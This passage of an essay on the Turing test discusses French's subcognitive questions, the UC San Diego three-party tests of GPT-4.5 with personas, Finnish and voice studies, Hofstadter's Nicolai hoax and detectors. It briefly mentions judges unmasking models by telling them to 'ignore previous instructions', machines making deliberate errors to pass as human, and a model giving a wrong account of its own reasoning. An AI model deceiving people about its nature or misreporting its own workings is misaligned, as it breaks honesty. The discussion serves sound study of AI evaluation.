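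This reply is ingenious, but optimising a program preserves its output without preserving everything it does. For example, a program may calculate the number of seconds in a day by multiplying 24 by 60 by 60. A faster version stores the number 86,400, so it gives the same answer but no longer multiplies anything. If thinking happens on the way to an answer, as multiplying does, then perhaps all the thinking took place while the procedure was filling in the table. McDermott gives good reason not to take Block's verdict for granted, but Block's principle that it matters how a reply came about still looks sound.

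Block's example does not support the claim that a clever programmer can always fake intelligence with tricks, though McDermott notes that many people have drawn this lesson from it. Block's machine succeeds because it has stored every possible conversation, whereas a program with only a few thousand tricks would soon run out of them.

### Flugly the film star

Robert French thought that a machine that passed the test would be intelligent, but that no machine would pass. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), he proposed that judges ask about associations that people form without noticing. For example, a judge could ask for a rating from 0 to 10 of "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal, or ask how suitable "Flugly" is as a name for a teddy bear or a glamorous film star. People aren't taught the answers at school, but most would agree that Flugly is a bad name for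 a film star. The judge could put such questions to a sample of people beforehand, and then see which witness's ratings were closer to theirs.

French called these questions *subcognitive*. He thought the associations behind them come from a lifetime of human experience, so the answers would expose a computer that had not lived as people do. This is a version of the claim that some abilities need a human history. In *Peeking behind the screen*, French (2000) added that the questions could reveal even physical differences between the witnesses. For instance, a judge might ask whether a mouthful of fizzy lemonade feels more like pins and needles or like a cold shower.

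French illustrated this with a fable about an island where the only flying things are seagulls. Two philosophers there decide that a machine can fly if nobody watching on radar can tell it from a seagull. Helicopters, jets and bats all fail this test because it tests for seagull flight. French concluded that the Turing test likewise tests for human intelligence, not intelligence in general.

French's fable is a persuasive argument that a machine could fail the test and still think, but Turing had already granted that failing shows very little. French's prediction that every machine will fail is more damaging, because a test that no machine passes can never provide evidence that a machine thinks.

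Peter Turney challenged the prediction in 2001 with a simple program that searched 350 million web pages. It measured how strongly two words are associated by comparing how often they occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

association of a and b = log₂ (share of pages with both ÷ (share with a × share with b))

Suppose that "purse" is on one page in 1,000 and "weapon" is on one in 500. By chance alone, both words would be on one page in 500,000, or 700 of the 350 million. If the program finds them together on 2,800 pages, four times as many, the association score is log₂ 4, or 2. Turney claimed that such scores could produce humanlike answers to French's questions. French replied in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions* that the method failed on even simple ones, because the scores did not show how the words were related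 or in what context. In the example, the score does not show whether people use purses as weapons or carry weapons in them.

Language models do take context into account, and they reproduce many human ratings. In 2024 Raja Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT models to rate how similar pairs of colours, musical pitches or tastes are. The models' ratings correlated with people's, although the models have never tasted anything. In 2025 Qihui Xu and colleagues compared models' ratings of about 4,400 English words with human ratings. The models agreed with people fairly well on qualities such as how pleasant a word is, less well on its connection with the senses, and least well on its connection with movements of the body. French would have predicted roughly this order, but text evidently conveys far more about human life than he expected.

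A patient judge could probably still use his method, though judges in real tests have mostly chatted with the witnesses. When GPT-4 chose nouns for invented adjectives such as "pepulative", it agreed with most people less often than guessing would. A witness who picks "serendipity" when asked for any word should also make the judge suspicious. People's answers vary too, so one answer proves little, and the judge would need to ask many questions and compare the answers with a survey of people.

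### Five minutes with a shy young person

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the best-known recent test at the University of California San Diego. They released the results as a preprint in 2025 and published the final version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, in 2026. The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each took four turns as judge and four as witness. The judge had up to five minutes to talk to a human witness and a machine on a split screen, then chose the one she thought was human and gave her reasons.

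The researchers tested GPT-4.5 and the largest version of Llama 3.1. In some games they told the model little more than that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge it was human. In others they added a persona, instructing the model to write like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they also tested GPT-4o without a persona and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that uses simple hand-written rules to turn the user's words into questions.

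The table gives the percentage of games in which judges took the machine for the human:

| Machine | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

Judges who could not tell the difference would choose the machine as the human half the time. In both groups, judges chose GPT-4.5 with the persona significantly more often than that, and so more often than they chose the real person. Even when GPT-4.5 had no persona, judges were right only 64 per cent of the time. This fulfilled Turing's prediction of at most 70 per cent, about 25 years later than he expected.

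The judges usually recognised ELIZA, which is evidence that the scores near 50 per cent did not come from a lack of effort. Five minutes might also be too short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 Prolific participants who had to talk for fifteen. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. Judges still could not reliably identify the two language models, taking GPT-5 for the human in 59 per cent of games and Llama in 56 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for ELIZA.

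Judges could ask about anything, but they made small talk in 61 per cent of the five-minute games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in half. Only 12 per cent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined. Judges were most often right when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, though perhaps only the shrewder judges thought of doing so. Asking about the weather or human experiences worked worst. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can easily imitate human answers to these questions because people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces.

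When judges explained their verdicts, they mostly mentioned style, the flow of the conversation or a gut feeling. One of the more reliable reasons was that a witness did not know something. American soldiers in the Second World War tried to expose German spies by asking who won the 1937 World Series or what Mickey Mouse's girlfriend was called. Today, a witness who could answer every such question would look more like a machine.

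Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness more directly than intelligence. More exactly, a score reflects how well a witness fits the judges' idea of a person and avoids their idea of a machine. This explains how a model can be judged human more often than real people, since the people were only being themselves. GPT-4.5 was told to act like a shy nineteen-year-old, and the people might have done as well with the same instruction.

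The persona's effect is good evidence for this reading. GPT-4.5 has the same weights with or without the persona, and so presumably the same ability to reason, but the persona doubled its score. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group, yet nobody would conclude that the two are about equally intelligent. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models won by making mistakes as people do. Turing foresaw this when he proposed that a machine should get sums wrong on purpose.

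Jones and Bergen deny that the persona makes the result a trick. They argue that every machine needs some instructions, and that style alone can't be enough because a machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because if most judges go by style, a machine with the right style can beat a person who types too formally.

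### Finns, climbers and voices

A model that passes among Americans may not pass elsewhere. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finland because it had presumably learned from much less Finnish than English and because spoken Finnish differs a lot from written Finnish. In earlier experiments without machines, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in the country struggled to pass as members of the majority.

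In May 2026, 36 Finns each questioned another participant and the model, with no time limit. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. The model passed by the standard that Segersven and Henttonen had set in advance.

Such a standard is easier to meet in a small study, because a machine passes if the researchers fail to show that judges do better than chance. The judges were right in 17 of 33 verdicts, so their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 69 per cent. The experiment also did not include ELIZA to check whether the judges could recognise an obvious machine. Still, the result does not support the prediction that the model would do badly in Finnish.

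Judges gave colloquial Finnish as a reason for their verdict in 23 rounds of questions, and only two of those verdicts were right. In one game, the judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. One said not to worry so much about what other people think. The other recommended taking up exercise sooner and buying Bitcoin at eighteen. The judge took the first witness for the human because of a missing comma and a colloquial verb, but it was the model. Judges did somewhat better when they relied on signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes.

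Segersven and Henttonen got their persona by describing the experiment to a model and asking it to suggest instructions. It proposed a young Finn who hesitates, forgets details and is sometimes sarcastic. Bergen had said that models may be able to seem human without being able to work out what that takes, but this model apparently could work it out when asked.

An earlier Finnish test of rock climbers had a different result. The model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. This fits French's argument better than the San Diego results do. Far fewer people have described what happens to a climber's forearms on a long route than have written about love or the weather, and other climbers can tell when a description is wrong.

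Machines do much worse when people can hear them. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded people talking to nine systems that listen and speak, including versions of GPT-4o and Gemini. Another 397 people listened to recordings and made 2,968 judgements about whether the second speaker was human. They took the systems for people between 7 and 31 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for real people speaking English and 70 per cent for real people speaking Chinese. The systems made sense and remembered what the other speaker had said, but their regular rhythm, their lack of breaths and "ums", and the way they expressed emotion made them sound like machines.

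These judges only listened, usually for less than a minute, and could not ask questions, so this was not a full Turing test. The systems also date from 2025 or earlier. But the contrast shows how much the typed format hides. Leaving out the voice makes sense in a test of thought, but there is no obvious reason to leave it out of a test of how humanlike a machine is.

### The program that was three students

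Hofstadter learned firsthand how much a judge's expectations matter. In 1983 he visited students at the University of Kansas who had been discussing whether computers could think. They told him that the Army was developing a program called Nicolai at nearby Fort Leavenworth, and offered to connect him to it by telephone during a party. He expected exposing it to be "a piece of cake".

Hofstadter typed to Nicolai for about an hour. It told him that feet are 12.0 inches and that information about arms was classified. He gave it the surname Rimsky-Korsakov, and it correctly said that the name had 14 letters and a hyphen. But when he asked how many letters there are in an ordinary envelope, it answered 18, the number of letters in the words "an ordinary envelope". He kept track of its stupid answers, and whenever it gave a clever reply, he thought of a fairly simple trick that could have produced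 it. He became seriously suspicious only when he asked about sex and Nicolai recommended *Gödel, Escher, Bach* as an excellent book on the subject.

Everyone laughed and took him downstairs to meet the three students who had been typing the answers. There had never been a program. The students had put in error messages and pointless decimals to sound mechanical. A few days earlier, an even simpler trick had fooled the rest of the class, when one of the three, Howard Darsche, answered as himself. Asked the colour of the sky, he wanted to know whether they meant by day or by night, and then said that at night it was dark purple with stars. After two or three hours of this, only one student was willing to call Nicolai intelligent.

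The class had talked to a human being but mostly did not think he was intelligent, because they believed he was a machine. People can evidently explain away almost any reply if they are sure where it came from. Expectations also misled some of the San Diego judges, who judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI would not be so rude.

The Nicolai case is a reason to be wary of judges, but it also supports Turing's design. Hofstadter's hosts had told him what he was talking to. In the three-party test, the judge knows only that one witness is a person and the other a machine, so she can't dismiss both as collections of tricks and has to compare them. This prevents the class's mistake, although she may still compare the wrong things, such as their commas.

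### Firing questions at a mind

Sandy hopes the test can do more than sort people from machines. Physicists can't see inside an atom, so they fire particles at it and infer its structure from how the particles scatter. Sandy thinks a judge can similarly infer a mind's organisation from its answers to questions. Chris replies that this method yields only hypotheses about the mind. Sandy points out that the same is true of atomic nuclei, and asks whether those are merely hypothetical too. Chris answers that atoms are much simpler than minds, and that physicists have confirmed their conclusions by many types of experiment.

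Chris has the stronger argument. Two minds can reach the same answer by different methods, as the two clerks did. Mistakes and speed might reveal the methods, but the designers of a machine in a Turing test have a reason to disguise both. Jones and Bergen's software delayed each of the models' messages according to its length, so the delay did not reveal how long the model had needed. Even Block's machine could store a suitable pause for each reply, and McDermott says it would have to, because a person takes longer to divide 40803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

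Hofstadter suggested a more revealing version of the test, in which the judge sees every keystroke as the witness types. She could watch typing errors, hesitations and changes of mind, which psychologists study to learn about mental processes. These would tell her more about a person, but a machine could imitate them, so to rely on them she would have to know already that they were genuine.

The words alone contain more information than judges use. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well various programs could identify the human witness in 557 pairs of transcripts from the five-minute San Diego games. The original judges had been right about 55 per cent of these pairs, and only 40 per cent when the machine had a persona. GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on how probable a language model would find each word, was right 89 per cent of the time, and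 its accuracy did not fall when the machine had a persona. Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 78 per cent of the time, but only 59 per cent when there was a persona. The detectors are newer than the models they identified and may have been trained on those models' writing, so they might do less well against current models.

GPT-4.5 was therefore indistinguishable from a person only to its human judges. But the traces GPTZero found show where the words came from and don't measure how well the witness understood the conversation. GPTZero was right about ELIZA only 59 per cent of the time because ELIZA's simple sentences don't resemble a language model's. Claude recognised ELIZA every time.

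A judge also can't rely on asking a machine how it thinks. Anthropic's model gave a wrong account of how it had added two numbers, and the researchers discovered this only by looking inside the model. Sandy says that nobody can handle a quark, but engineers can read and change every weight in a language model, so they have less need for indirect evidence such as conversation. Conversation is still useful for suggesting what to look for inside the model.

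### Harder questions

Turing cared most about using the test as evidence of thought. A single win is very weak evidence. Two people competing to seem human would each win half their games on average, while ELIZA won 23 per cent of its games. If ELIZA is our example of something that doesn't think, one win only about doubles the odds that a witness thinks. A score above 50 per cent over hundreds of games is much stronger evidence, because ELIZA would almost never reach it.

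Passing the Turing test is still evidence only about what the judges tested. The judges in San Diego hardly tested reasoning, so GPT-4.5's success there, like PARRY's with the psychiatrists, is evidence more about its manner than its intelligence. There is better evidence that such models can reason, including their results on reasoning tests.

Jones and Bergen propose harder versions of the test, lasting an hour or more, with expert judges, rewards for being right and a chance to practise with feedback. A machine that passed would have handled whatever exceptions a determined expert could think of, and it would be hard to argue that it lacked common sense. Passing would be much weaker evidence that it felt anything, because an expert has no better question to ask about feelings than a beginner does, unless Sandy is right that unfeeling machines can't talk so well.

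To test a particular ability, a judge may not need a hidden human witness. She could ask the machine about Jack's kite, the marbles and the dollar bill and check its answers. The witness is useful mainly when she doesn't know what a good answer looks like, or when she would otherwise hold the machine to a standard that people don't meet.
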